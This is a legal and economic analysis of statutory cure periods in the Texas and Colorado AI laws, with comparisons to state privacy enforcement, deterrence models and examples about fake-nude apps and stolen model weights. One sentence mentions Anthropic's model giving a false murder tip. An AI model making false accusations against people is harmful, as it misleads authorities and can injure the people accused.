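Each January from 2028, the attorney general must report how many cure periods the state offered, how many companies failed to cure in time, and in how many cases no cure was possible. The last figure should give some idea of what the attorney general considers curable. But the reporting duty is in the same subsection as the cure rule and expires with it, so there will be only two reports, in 2028 and 2029. They may cover few cases, because the legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year and assumed the work would take 0.4 of a full-time position.

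The penalty is up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. If the state discovers a further violation after it has sued, the company can still be penalized even if it cures that violation within 60 days of written notice, but the court may count the cure in its favor when setting the penalty. A legislature could treat irreversible harm the same way, giving the company credit for acting quickly without waiving the penalty.

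### California's rule for data breaches

California has answered the question more clearly for data theft. Section 1798.150 of its Civil Code lets consumers sue when someone steals certain unencrypted personal information because a business failed to maintain reasonable security. Consumers can claim statutory damages, originally $100 to $750 per person per incident, without proving a loss. Before suing for those damages, they must give the business 30 days' notice. If a cure is possible and the business cures the violation in that time, they can't sue for statutory damages.

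In 2020 California voters approved Proposition 24, which amended this section so that introducing reasonable security after a breach "does not constitute a cure with respect to that breach", and people whose records were stolen can still sue.

The sentence rules out one possible cure but doesn't define what counts as one. A business that recovered a stolen drive and could prove that nobody had opened the files might persuade a court that it had cured the violation. It is hard to see how a business could do so once the records are for sale on a criminal forum.

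| Rule | Ending the conduct | Preventing a repeat | Repairing the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI act | Needed, on any plausible reading | Needed | Not mentioned |
| Colorado AI act | Left to the attorney general | Left to the attorney general | Left to the attorney general |
| California breach rule | Not enough | Not enough | Probably needed |

A legislature could easily adapt California's sentence to AI by providing, for instance, that changing a system after it has produced an unlawful image does not cure the violation for that image. A company could still cure a missing disclosure.

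### An image generator, day by day

Suppose a company in Dallas sells an app whose only function is to turn an uploaded photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. The company advertises the app to teenagers for use on their classmates, and the app makes 1,000 images a day.

The Texas ban clearly applies only to an app this crude. Grok also answers questions and draws landscapes, so Texas would struggle to prove that xAI built it with the sole intent of producing illegal images. Even the company in Dallas could blame its users, because under the act a defendant isn't liable if another person uses its system in a prohibited way. The state would answer that the company broke the law itself by developing and distributing the app.

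The attorney general learns of the app from a complaint, investigates, and sends a notice, which the company receives on day 0. The company could disable the app in an afternoon but waits until the morning of day 59. Colorado's act doesn't cover the app, because the app doesn't make decisions about anyone's job, loan or housing. The table shows what would happen if Colorado's cure rule applied anyway.

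| Day | Texas | Colorado's cure rule, if it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The attorney general sends the notice and can't sue yet. | The attorney general chooses between suing immediately and sending a notice. |
| 1 to 58 | The app keeps running, and the attorney general can't ask for an injunction under the act. | If the state has sued, a judge can order the company to stop. If it has sent a notice, the app keeps running. |
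| 59 | The company disables the app, changes its policies and sends its written statement. This is the last day on which it can do so. | A company that received a notice disables the app, with a day to spare. |
| 60 | The attorney general can sue, but only if the company hasn't cured the violation. | A company that received a notice can still cure. |
| 61 | No change. | The attorney general can sue a company that received a notice and didn't cure. |

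By the morning of day 59, the app has made 59,000 images since the notice. If disabling it counts as a cure, the company owes Texas nothing. The company's statement doesn't have to cover deleting the images stored on its computers, let alone contacting the classmates.

The attorney general could dispute the cure and sue on day 60, arguing that the violation is uncurable because the images are still circulating. If the court agreed, the company would owe $80,000 to $200,000 per violation. But the act bans developing or distributing the system, not making each image, so a court might well count only one violation. The maximum of $200,000 would then come to about $3.40 for each image made after the notice. The state might try to raise the total by counting each download of the app as a separate violation.

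If the company had left the app running through day 60, it could also owe the daily penalty. The act doesn't specify when the daily count begins, but if a court counted 60 days from the notice, the penalty would be between $120,000 and $2.4 million. Closing the app a day or two earlier could therefore avoid that penalty, but closing it on day 1 instead of day 59 would save the company nothing under the act.

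Under Colorado's rule, the attorney general probably wouldn't have to decide whether a cure was possible. A company that builds and advertises an app for an illegal purpose has presumably broken the law knowingly, so the state could sue on day 0. How soon the app stopped would then depend on the court. If it stopped on day 7, it would have made 7,000 images instead of 59,000.

Colorado's separate Chatbot Safety Act, which also takes effect in January 2027, comes closer to this example. It requires chatbot operators to protect minors from sexually explicit content, and the Colorado Department of Law's draft would require operators' annual reports to cover cases in which a chatbot showed a minor a fake intimate image. It is less clear whether an operator would get 60 days to cure, because the act is in the same part of the state's code as the cure rule, but that rule mentions only developers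 and deployers.

Hiring software is a more typical case for Colorado's main act. Suppose an employer uses software to score job applicants and rejects 400 of them without sending the explanations that the act requires within 30 days. The attorney general sends a notice, and on day 59 the employer mails all 400 explanations. The attorney general would probably accept this as a cure, since the applicants now have the information and can ask for corrections and a review. But an applicant who finds that the software had her work history wrong may also find that someone else started the job two months ago, in which case the cure does not get her the job.

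### Other laws during the cure period

Prosecutors wouldn't have to wait for the cure period to end. The 60-day rule restricts only the attorney general, and the Texas ban on image generators refers to two sections of the state's penal code, on child sexual abuse material and on sexual deepfakes. A local prosecutor could charge the people who made the images, and perhaps the app's owners, though proving a crime takes more evidence than proving a civil violation. People in the images can still request their removal under the federal Take It Down Act.

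Texas also has a faster civil law, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The attorney general normally has to contact a company seven days before suing under it, but can skip this step if delay would cause immediate and irreparable injury. A company that stops the conduct after being contacted can still face an injunction. The state would need evidence of deception, for instance that the company falsely claimed its app rejected photos of children. Even so, this older law shows that Texas legislators knew how to write an exception for irreparable harm.

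The company might object that the AI act bars the attorney general from suing under any law during the 60 days, because it forbids her to "bring an action" without limiting that to actions under the act. The objection is weak, because the notice concerns violations of the AI act, and the legislature is unlikely to have meant to let a company under notice break every other law for two months. But litigating the point would use up time the state was trying to save.

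The act overrides local rules on the use of AI and gives individuals no right to sue, so a classmate who wanted damages would have to rely on other law. Colorado's act doesn't create a right to sue either, but it expressly preserves existing rights under discrimination, consumer protection and product liability law. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination can therefore pursue that claim while the employer's cure period is running.

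### Stolen weights

Neither state's act covers poor security for model weights. The Texas bans mostly concern what a company builds or uses a system to do, and Colorado's duties concern notices, explanations and reviews. The Colorado bill as introduced mentioned model weights only to clarify that companies need not disclose them. The Texas act extends an existing duty to help secure personal data to include data in AI systems, but a thief can copy a model's weights without touching any customer's records. An unreleased model may be the one most worth stealing, but Texas can't collect a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed.

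The wording of these cure rules still matters for weights, because a legislature that created a duty to protect them might copy an existing rule. Suppose it copied the Texas rule, and a thief then took a developer's weights through a security flaw. The developer could fix the flaw, rewrite its policies, send its documents by day 59 and claim a cure, while the thief kept the weights. Under Colorado's rule, the attorney general could decide that no cure was possible and sue immediately. Under a rule modeled on California's wording, better security wouldn't cure the violation with respect to that theft.

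## How a right to cure changes the incentive to prevent harm

A developer that expects 60 days to fix its security after a notice has less reason to fix it beforehand. The size of this effect depends mainly on how likely a notice is and what else the developer could lose. Economists usually analyze such decisions as Gary Becker analyzed crime.

Becker (1974) assumed in *Crime and Punishment* that a person commits an offense if he expects to gain more from it than from other uses of his time and money. The number of offenses then depends on the chance of conviction, the punishment, and anything else that affects the choice, such as how law-abiding people are. Economists apply the same reasoning to companies. In the simplest version, which Heyes (2000) describes in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a company complies if compliance costs no more than the fine multiplied by the chance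 of having to pay it.

### The calculation

Let c be the yearly cost of complying, p the chance that a violator gets a notice during the year, and F the penalty. Without a right to cure, a violator expects to pay pF, so a company motivated only by the law complies when c is less than pF. Suppose adequate security for a model's weights costs $2 million a year, one violator in five gets a notice each year, and the penalty is $50 million. Breaking the law then costs an average of $10 million a year, so the company pays for the security.

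With an unconditional right to cure, the company can spend nothing and wait to see whether a notice comes. If one does, it spends the $2 million and owes no penalty, so waiting costs pc, or $400,000 on average. This is less than c whenever p is below 1. The penalty F no longer affects the calculation, so a legislature could raise it from $50 million to $5 billion without changing the company's decision.

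An unconditional right to cure also prevents a government from making up for fewer inspections with higher fines. Under Becker's approach, if offenders are indifferent to risk, the state can normally catch half as many of them, double the fine, and deter them just as well for less money.

Suppose also that poor security brings a 1 percent yearly chance of a theft that does $1 billion of irreversible harm to other people, and that good security would prevent it. Waiting saves the company $1.6 million on average and exposes everyone else to an expected loss of $10 million.

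A legislature could deny the cure once such harm has occurred. Let h be the yearly chance of the harm and U the penalty for it. Waiting now costs pc + hU, and the company complies early only if this is more than c, so U must exceed c(1 − p)/h, which is $160 million with these numbers. The original $50 million penalty would be too small, because the company now has a 1 percent chance of paying it instead of a 20 percent chance, and waiting would cost only $900,000. Texas's largest penalty for an uncurable violation, $200,000, would have to apply more than 800 times.

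For simplicity, the calculation covers a single year and assumes that the company can pay whatever it owes. It also assumes that the state always discovers the harm and traces it to the right company. If the state did so only half the time, U would have to exceed $320 million. Finally, it assumes that the company can complete the cure before the deadline and that the cure costs no more than earlier compliance would have.

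### Why companies comply when fines are rare

Becker's approach seems to predict more lawbreaking than regulators find. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington published figures on American pollution enforcement. In Connecticut, according to Heyes, officials issued notices for about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, with an average penalty of $221. Yet most companies appeared to comply most of the time.

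Cason and Gangadharan (2006) set out Harrington's explanation formally in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. In the model, the regulator sorts companies into two groups. Inspectors rarely visit the lenient group, and fines there are low. A company caught violating the rules moves to a strict group, with more inspections and higher fines. It has a chance of returning only if an inspector later finds it in compliance. An inspection always reveals whether a company is complying.

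In this model, companies with very low compliance costs always comply and companies with very high compliance costs never do. A company in between breaks the law while it is in the lenient group, complies after inspectors catch it, and breaks the law again once it returns to the lenient group. In the strict group, it complies both to avoid the fine and to get back to the lenient group, so a modest fine produces more compliance than it could alone.

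Heyes describes a version in which violators in the lenient group pay nothing, which is close to a right to cure a first violation. By the model's logic, no company in that group would spend anything on compliance until an inspector caught it. The regulator still gets good average compliance with few fines. That may be enough for smoke, which does damage roughly in proportion to the time a factory spends polluting. Good average compliance is much less useful for protecting model weights, because a thief can steal them during a single security lapse.

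Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students at Purdue University, whose earnings depended on their choices. In the most relevant condition, compliance cost 200 experimental dollars. A student in the strict group faced a 50 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 300, so the average fine for violating was 150, less than the cost of complying. But a student who passed an inspection had a 90 percent chance of returning to the lenient group, where inspections were rarer and the fine was 50. The model predicted that students would always comply in the strict group and never in the lenient one. They complied 63 percent of the time in the strict group and 11 percent in the lenient one, so they generally waited until they were in the strict group to comply, though less consistently than the model predicted.

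There is less evidence from real companies. Cason and Gangadharan cite two studies. Helland studied American paper mills and found that regulators inspected violators more often for a quarter or two. Eckert studied Canadian petroleum storage sites and found that inspections slightly deterred later violations. Raymond (1999) showed in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* that Harrington's theoretical result may fail when companies have different compliance costs and the regulator doesn't know them.

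Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, proposed a different explanation, in which a regulator tolerates some violations in exchange for compliance elsewhere. Suppose complying would cost a company $15,000 at each of its two plants, and the largest fine is $10,000 per plant. If the regulator fines every violation, the company pays $20,000 and complies at neither plant. If the regulator offers to overlook the violation at one plant as long as the company complies at the other, the company accepts, because $15,000 is less than $20,000. The bargain works only because the regulator can threaten to fine both plants, and a statute that makes the regulator forgive every violation cured in time removes that threat.

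Firms' compliance may also be less puzzling than Harrington thought. In *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, Nyborg and Telle (2006) examined Norwegian companies, which inspectors visited less than once a year and seldom fined. Minor violations were common, and officials treated them leniently. Serious violations seemed rare, as Harrington would have expected, but they carried a credible threat of harsh punishment. Nyborg and Telle concluded that this pattern fits the standard theory fairly well, though managers may also avoid serious violations for other reasons.

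### When warnings help

Warnings can raise compliance in some conditions. *The Role of Warnings in Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2003) describes a regulator with a fixed budget for prosecutions. The regulator can win the full penalty from each violator when there are few, but when there are many, it has less to spend on each case and wins smaller penalties. If penalties fall below the cost of complying, every company stops complying and the regulator loses control. This can happen by accident, because companies that mean to comply sometimes make mistakes.

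In their example, 1,000 companies can each comply for $20,000. The regulator has $100,000 to spend, and each dollar spent on a case brings in two dollars of penalty, up to the legal maximum. With more than ten violators, the penalty for each falls below the $20,000 cost of complying. If each company has a 0.8 percent chance of making a mistake, eight will violate in a typical period, but there is an 18 percent chance that more than ten will. If the regulator warns violators first, it has to prosecute only companies that make the mistake twice, and the chance of having to prosecute more than ten practically disappears.

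This works because companies in the model gain nothing by waiting. Inspectors visit every company in every period, so p is 1, and a company that complies after a warning pays extra to prove it. Nyborg and Telle caution that their conclusions may not hold where detection is unlikely or companies benefit from delay. If complying costs c and complying late costs an extra V, a company complies early only when p(c + V) exceeds c. In the example of the $2 million security program, where one violator in five gets a notice, V would have to exceed $8 million.

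A duty to file a yearly safety report comes close to Nyborg and Telle's assumptions. The regulator knows which developers must file and can see at once who hasn't filed, so it can use its lawyers only against those who ignore a reminder. Poor security inside a developer's data center is almost the opposite case, because the regulator can't easily see it.

Warnings can also protect innocent companies from inspectors' mistakes. Rousseau (2005), in *The use of warnings when intended and measured emissions differ*, modeled an agency whose measurements sometimes overstate a factory's emissions. If the agency can only issue fines, it punishes some companies that obeyed the law, and others spend money cutting emissions well below the limit to avoid a mistaken fine. Rousseau let the agency answer a first, small violation with a warning and more frequent inspections, while larger violations still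 brought an immediate fine.

The warnings reduced both problems, but companies with middling costs took advantage of them. In her example, the limit is 100 tons of carbon dioxide, and many companies emit 110, the highest level at which an accurate reading doesn't lead to a fine the first time. Whether society gains overall depends on how much it values cleaner air. At €5 per ton, adding warnings raised total welfare by 7.6 percent. Above €5.67 per ton, fines alone did better, unless fining an innocent company was costly to society. At €10, each wrongful fine would have to do more than €2,879 of damage to justify the warnings.

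Rousseau chose these values for illustration, but the logic applies to other harms. When a rule prevents greater harm, warnings are worthwhile only if wrongful fines also have a higher cost. The published version, *The use of warnings in the presence of errors* (Rousseau, 2009), found that warnings improved on fines alone when errors were small. An AI regulator may well make errors, since two reasonable tests of whether a hiring system discriminates can give conflicting results. A regulator is less likely to be wrong about whether a developer left its model weights on an unprotected server.

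Some violators don't know the law. *Optimal Warning Strategies* (Mungan, 2013) models punishing them as harmful to society because it reduces their trust in the authorities. A warning teaches them the rule without that harm, but it doesn't deter first offenses by people who already know the rule. Mungan concludes that warnings suit new laws that few people have heard of, and become less useful as a law ages. He does not recommend them for very harmful acts that nearly everyone knows are illegal, such as murder. On this reasoning, a temporary cure period suits a small landlord who has just come under Colorado's AI act much better than it suits a frontier developer with a legal department.

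### Testing the premises

The case against an unconditional right to cure assumes that companies respond mainly to legal costs. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, Telle's report on a natural field experiment in Norway, offers some support. Violations fell substantially after an audit, but more frequent audits had a negligible effect. Telle attributes this to the regulator's heavy use of warnings. This is roughly what the assumption predicts, since a company that expects only a warning has little legal reason to comply before it is audited.

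By contrast, an earlier Norwegian study, *Effects of inspections on plants' regulatory and environmental performance* (Telle, 2004), found that plants with a higher chance of inspection were less likely to violate the rules but had higher emissions. Inspectors may have visited dirtier plants more often, but a company can still satisfy an inspector without reducing the harm that the rules exist to prevent.

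The argument also requires notices to be late or rare, as they often are in environmental law. Heyes cites a 1979 General Accounting Office report, which estimated that only 3 percent of the pollution sources officially listed as complying with air pollution limits actually complied. The small number of privacy complaints in Utah suggests that consumers don't report much either. Companies can also make detection harder. A factory, for example, can buy the land around it to keep inspectors' remote sensors at a distance. A right to cure weakens the incentive to avoid detection, though, because a company that is caught has to pay for the cure instead of the fine.

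Some violations, however, are easy for anyone to see, such as a required disclosure missing from a website. If p is 0.95, waiting saves a company only 5 percent of the cost of compliance, and a busy manager may prefer to comply right away.

Whether harm comes before the notice depends on the violation. An app that makes fake nudes starts doing harm on the day it opens, so a notice can only come afterward. The theft of a model's weights may come before or after the notice. A company with a 20 percent yearly chance of a notice waits five years for one on average, and in the example the chance that the theft happens before the notice arrives is about 5 percent. Even the company may learn of the harm late, as Anthropic did with its model's false murder tip.

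Finally, the argument is weakest in assuming that a company loses little by waiting. A company that can't finish the cure in 60 days still faces the penalty. In the example, complying early is cheaper if the company sees more than a one in six chance of missing the deadline. Adding a line to a chatbot takes an afternoon, but securing model weights against skilled thieves may require new hardware and months of work. A short cure period therefore weakens the incentive less when the fix is slow, provided that the state requires a finished cure rather than a promising start.

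Complying late can also cost more than complying early. A developer that trained a model on data it had no right to use may have to retrain it, whereas it could have left the data out at the start. But since a notice comes only one year in five, waiting still costs less on average unless the late fix costs more than $10 million, five times the cost of complying on time.

### Reputation, insurance and conscience

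A company may have reasons other than the penalty to prevent harm, since it may also lose customers, face lawsuits under other laws, or pay a higher insurance premium. If it expects to lose L when the harm occurs, L has the same effect in the calculation as the penalty U. A company that would lose more than $160 million from a theft will pay for the security early, whether or not the statute allows a cure.

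This objection is strongest for the theft of a valuable model. A frontier developer could easily lose more than $160 million if a competitor got its best model, so it has good reason to guard the weights even without state involvement. Meta presumably lost much less when LLaMA leaked, since it soon gave the successor away.

A company counts only its own losses. If an incident would cost it $100 million and outsiders $1 billion, waiting costs the company $1.4 million a year on average, which is less than the $2 million it would spend on security. The gap between the company's losses and outsiders' losses is wider when the victims aren't customers. For example, people who pay for an app that makes fake nude images of their classmates are unlikely to leave because the app harms those classmates.

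Publicity helps only if the public hears about the violation. Heyes describes the hope that regulators can shame polluters into improving by publishing their records. Nyborg and Telle assume that a prosecution attracts more disapproval than a warning. That seems right, but a confidential cure letter attracts none. Nyborg and Telle also point out that the press gives each case less attention when there are many.

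Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing harm. An insurer that would have to pay for a theft can inspect the company's security before selling it a policy, and can charge more if the security is poor. But it has no reason to care about harm beyond the policy's limit. Other liability has a similar weakness, because a company can't lose more than it has.

The people who decide whether to prevent harm may not bear the company's losses. In *Profitable Misconduct*, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) analyzed cases where deterrence is weak and harmful misconduct is profitable. They found that managers' pay contracts often undermine enforcement, whether the state targets the company or the managers. They also found that lower penalties for companies that report themselves or set up compliance programs can increase harm by making misconduct more profitable. A right to cure goes further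 than these reductions because it removes the whole penalty.

Many managers would protect the public even if it cost their company money. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) note that researchers outside economics attribute high compliance partly to social norms and corporate culture. Heyes reports that, in economists' estimates, companies would still report some of their violations if every enforcement variable were zero. Anthropic and OpenAI's decision to withhold their cryptographic methods is an example from AI.

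Penalties can weaken social norms. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied day-care centers where parents sometimes picked up their children late. When some centers introduced a small fine for being ten minutes late or more, the number of late parents rose sharply and stayed high. One explanation is that parents who used to feel guilty now felt they were paying for a service. This is a fair reason not to fine a well-meaning company for a trivial mistake. It is a weaker reason for a right to cure serious violations, because promising in advance to forgive a first violation may also make it seem acceptable.

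Norms also vary between companies. If nine out of ten developers would protect their model weights anyway, a right to cure does little harm among those nine. The penalty is necessary for the tenth, whose model could do just as much damage if stolen.

### Which changes restore the motive

Complying early costs $2 million a year in the example, so a rule restores the motive if it makes waiting cost more than that.

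| Rule | Yearly cost of waiting | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| No right to cure | pF | $10 million |
| Unconditional right to cure | pc | $0.4 million |
| Cure for a first violation only | pc until the first notice, then pF | $0.4 million, then $10 million |
| No cure for knowing violations, which the state can prove half the time | half of pF plus half of pc | $5.2 million |
| Cure, but the company repays everything it saved | c on average | $2 million |
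| No cure after harm, with a penalty of $50 million | pc + hU | $0.9 million |
| No cure after harm, with a penalty of $1 billion | pc + hU | $10.4 million |

Limiting the right to cure to a first violation makes a company careful only after its first notice. Until then it can wait as before, for five years on average. A company that expects to make honest mistakes might save its one cure for them, but a less scrupulous company could put each new product in a new subsidiary with no earlier violations.

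Sparing first-time violators may also waste the state's best opportunity to deter violations. Shimshack and Ward (2018) found that, under the Clean Water Act, an additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at companies that rarely broke the rules. Regulators seldom had to carry out the threat against these companies, so maintaining it took few resources. The companies were not more afraid of punishment than others.

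Denying a cure for knowing violations, as Colorado does, targets companies that plan to wait. The state doesn't have to prove knowledge every time. With a $50 million penalty, a company complies early if it thinks the state would prove knowledge in more than one case in six. The same threshold applies when a regulator can choose whether to warn first. If the regulator fines more than one violator in six without a warning, and companies can't predict which, they no longer gain by waiting. Mungan's model allows for such a mixture of warnings and fines.

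A rule that depends on what a company knew rewards the company for not finding out. A developer that never tests its security can truthfully say it didn't know about a vulnerability. A legislature can reduce this problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, though such ignorance is also hard to prove.

A state doesn't need to prove a company's state of mind to make it repay what it saved by waiting. Suppose the company gets its notice in the fifth year, repays four years of savings with interest, and pays for that year's security. It has then spent as much as it would have by complying from the start, so the state has to add at least a small penalty to make early compliance cheaper. If the state can recover only the last year or two of savings, the company again saves money by waiting.

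Denying a cure once harm has occurred is the change that most directly addresses irreversible harm, but it depends on a large penalty for an event that most companies will never experience. If the yearly chance of harm in the example were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the penalty U would have to exceed $1.6 billion, which many companies could not pay. This rule therefore works better alongside one that can apply to a careless company before a theft occurs, such as Colorado's exception for knowing violations.

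## The case for cure periods and their record in privacy law

The company in the $2 million security example knew what the law required and decided to wait. Supporters of cure periods usually have a different violator in mind, such as a shop owner who doesn't know that her state requires an appeal process for data requests. If most violators are like her, a warning may do as much good as a fine, and it costs everyone less.

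### Honest mistakes

New laws are often vague, so companies can break them while trying to obey. Connecticut's privacy act requires companies that sell personal data to disclose this clearly and conspicuously, but it doesn't define the phrase. In its *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026), the Connecticut Attorney General's office borrowed a definition from federal advertising guidance. It then questioned whether a link at the bottom of a web page is conspicuous enough, while acknowledging that companies commonly put it there. A company that followed this common practice could reasonably be surprised by a fine.

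AI laws leave even more to judgment. Colorado requires human review of some automated decisions where it is "commercially reasonable", and two honest landlords could disagree about what that means. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had such cases in mind when it asked Colorado to treat isolated errors differently from systemic ones. But the argument covers only unclear duties, and a company doesn't need 60 days to work out that a ban on fake nude images of children applies to an app that makes them.

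Small businesses have a further excuse, since a clinic with nine employees probably can't pay lawyers to study a new law before it takes effect, as a frontier developer can. Many of the businesses that Connecticut's act has covered since July 2026 are likely to be small, because it now applies to any that process the data of more than 35,000 residents, down from 100,000, and to any that sell personal data or process sensitive data.

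Connecticut's legislators accepted this argument but did not give every company a permanent right to cure. Their act lets the attorney general decide whether to offer a cure and lists factors to consider, including the company's size, the likelihood of injury to the public, and whether human or technical error caused the violation. The attorney general can therefore warn the clinic and sue the developer. Texas's privacy act does nearly the opposite, exempting small businesses from most duties and giving the larger companies it covers a permanent right to cure.

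### Letters instead of lawsuits

Attorneys general have few people to enforce these laws. In early 2025, Oregon's privacy unit had two lawyers and two analysts, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Enforcement Report* (2025) on the law's first six months. Suppose these four people work a combined 7,000 hours a year, a cure letter takes 50 hours, and a contested lawsuit takes 2,000. The unit could then finish 140 letters or three lawsuits a year.

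A letter can also avoid an argument over whether the law applies. One Connecticut company answered a cure notice that it had too few customers for the act to cover it, but changed its practices anyway because it hoped to grow. In court, it would probably have fought over the number of customers. Letters also protect companies that have done nothing wrong. Oregon sometimes sent an informal inquiry after a complaint and learned that the company was already complying.

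These are good reasons to let a regulator send letters, but not to require it by statute. An office with four employees will settle most small cases by letter even without a requirement. The requirement matters when the office would rather sue, and it can then take up staff time instead of saving it. Utah's attorney general made this complaint about companies that had already ignored letters from other states.

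### Openness and innovation

Some supporters of cure periods worry that companies will hide their problems if they fear punishment. Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan made this argument in *Going by the Book* (1982), a study of American inspectors. They thought that officials who punished every breach made companies resentful and less willing to share the information officials needed to find serious dangers.

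The Connecticut Attorney General's *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025) describes an inquiry into a large retailer's announcement that customers would be able to pay by having their palms scanned. The office asked how the retailer would obtain customers' consent and, after the retailer answered, resolved its concerns "upfront".

But a right to cure does little to encourage a company to come forward. The cure period starts with the state's notice, so a company that reports its own security flaw gets the same protection as one that hides the flaw until an inspector finds it. The second company may do better, since an inspector may never find the flaw.

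Penalties for unclear duties may also keep useful products off the market. When Governor Polis signed Colorado's original AI act in 2024, he told legislators he was worried about its effect on the industry. Bloomberg Law's *New Texas AI Law Seeks to Balance Safety, Innovation* (2026) presents the Texas act as an example of restricting harmful uses without stifling innovation. A cure period may help because a small company that isn't sure whether its tutoring software meets every rule can release it and correct it if the state objects, instead of abandoning it for fear of a $200,000 penalty.

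Releasing first and correcting later works for tutoring software because the company can change it for every student overnight, but it works much less well for an open-weight model.

### Responsive regulation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), legal scholar Ian Ayres and criminologist John Braithwaite developed the best-known theory behind warning companies before penalizing them. They proposed that regulators normally start with persuasion and turn to harsher measures only if a company doesn't respond. They pictured the measures as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, where most cases end, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, and finally the suspension and loss of the company's license.

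The theory draws on a repeated game between a regulator and a company. Both save money if the company tries to obey and the regulator is flexible about small lapses. But the company can gain in the short run by evading the rules while the regulator is flexible, and the regulator can easily win penalties against a company that has been open with it. Ayres and Braithwaite recommended a version of tit for tat in which the regulator cooperates until the company evades the rules, then punishes it, and forgives it once it complies again.

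A cure letter resembles the lower part of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, but a mandatory cure period departs from their theory, which lets the regulator choose where to start. Braithwaite later argued that regulators should begin with dialogue even when a nuclear plant has broken safety rules, unless they have compelling reasons to skip it. Colorado's attorney general can skip the cure period when no cure is possible, but the Texas AI act makes no such exception.

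Ayres and Braithwaite also thought persuasion works best when the company knows the regulator can go as far as shutting it down. A Texas company that receives a cure letter knows nothing stronger can follow for 60 days. Tit for tat assumes that the next round matters. If a thief copies a developer's model weights in the first round, neither punishing nor forgiving the developer in the second will recover the weights.

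Connecticut follows the theory more closely when companies report data breaches late. Companies must report a breach within 60 days of discovering it. In 2025 the attorney general's office sent 63 warning letters about late reports, but it demanded money in some of the worst cases. Omni Healthcare, which took more than fourteen months to report a ransomware attack, paid $105,000. The office has also said a company that reports late again after a warning may face higher penalties for a willful violation. The breach law gives companies no right to cure, so the office could choose between a warning and a penalty.

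### What companies did after a letter

The most encouraging figure comes from California, which began sending cure notices on July 1, 2020, the first day it could enforce its privacy act. A year later, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that 75 percent of the businesses that received a notice had acted to comply within 30 days, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Attorney General Sees Great Progress with CCPA Enforcement* (2021). The other 25 percent were either still within their 30 days or under investigation, so the final failure rate could have been anywhere from almost zero to about a quarter.

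Bonta's first public penalty under the act came in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million over allegations that it had illegally sold data (Byte Back, 2022). Sephora had received a notice and, according to the state, failed to cure in time.

Connecticut's legislature required the state's attorney general to report how many violations companies had cured in the first six months. The office had sent more than a dozen notices but couldn't give that number because every case had needed further follow-up, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Report to the General Assembly's General Law Committee* (2024). Several companies had updated their policies quickly, and some had made more improvements than the office asked for, but others' changes hadn't fully resolved the problem.

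By April 2025 the office had sent more than two dozen notices about privacy policies, and nearly all the companies had taken steps to comply. In a notice dated November 9, 2023, the office told TicketNetwork, an online ticket marketplace, that its privacy policy was hard to read, omitted key rights and included tools that didn't work. The company had 60 days to fix these problems but didn't finish until December 2024, about eleven months late, even though the fix mostly meant rewriting a web page. It paid $85,000 in Connecticut's first settlement under the act. Mintz's *No More Warnings* (2025) says the settlement followed repeated warnings.

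Some cures involved more than new text. Connecticut's attorney general was concerned that two telehealth companies were sending sensitive health information to companies such as Meta and Google through tracking software. After a cure notice, one of the telehealth companies changed how it asked patients for consent, added disclosures and assessed the risks of its data processing. These changes protected future patients, but the attorney general's list of improvements doesn't include recovering or deleting any information that Meta or Google might already have had.

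Oregon's privacy unit received 214 complaints in the law's first year and set aside 123 that were outside the law or concerned exempt organizations or data. From the remaining 91, it opened and closed 38 cure-letter cases, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Enforcement Report* (2025). After the first six months, the unit reported that most companies fixed their privacy notices or request forms quickly. It sent 20 data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, a "light" letter asking them only to mention Oregon's law in their privacy notices.

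In New Jersey, lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke checked what some companies had changed after receiving the ten letters that the state released, and reported their findings on the firm's blog, Regulatory Oversight. One company had thoroughly reorganized its section on state privacy rights, created an email address for appeals and revised its list of the data it shares. Another had made smaller changes and still seemed to send people exercising their rights to a single "unsubscribe" page. A third had last replaced its notice almost a year after the letter, possibly as part of an update for many states. New Jersey had closed all three cases, so a closed case doesn't necessarily mean that the company fixed everything within 30 days.

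### What these figures can't show

Regulators mostly sent letters about defects they could see. All ten New Jersey recipients had registered as data brokers in California, whose public list gives other states an easy place to start. The lawyers think officials then looked for obvious faults in the companies' privacy notices. A high cure rate for missing text is weak evidence of how quickly a developer would secure its model weights, or of whether securing them would help after a theft.

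Connecticut's choices suggest that violation notices suit some violations better than others. In the first year of the state's privacy rules for minors, the office sent only two notices and relied more on requests for information. It explained that many of the problems were complex, weren't apparent on the surface and were "not easily" fixed.

When companies had already lost people's data, the office sought settlements instead. Illuminate Education, which makes software for schools, had failed to take basic security measures before a breach that affected more than 26,000 Connecticut students. It agreed to improve its security and to pay Connecticut, New York and California a total of $5.1 million. Connecticut brought such cases under other laws, which may partly explain the different approach. Still, the office didn't accept better security after the breach as enough.

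Oregon's published cases, like New Jersey's, leave out many failures because the state keeps open cases confidential. If an office sends 20 letters, closes 10 cases and is still arguing with the other 10 companies, someone who sees only the closed cases will think every company complied.

The most important gap in the evidence concerns companies that never received a letter. The states' figures begin when the letter goes out, so they don't show whether the right to cure led companies to put off complying until then. A cure rate of 100 percent would be possible even if every company had waited for its letter. To find out whether the right makes companies wait, researchers would have to compare similar companies with and without it, perhaps by checking privacy notices just before and just after it expires in one state.

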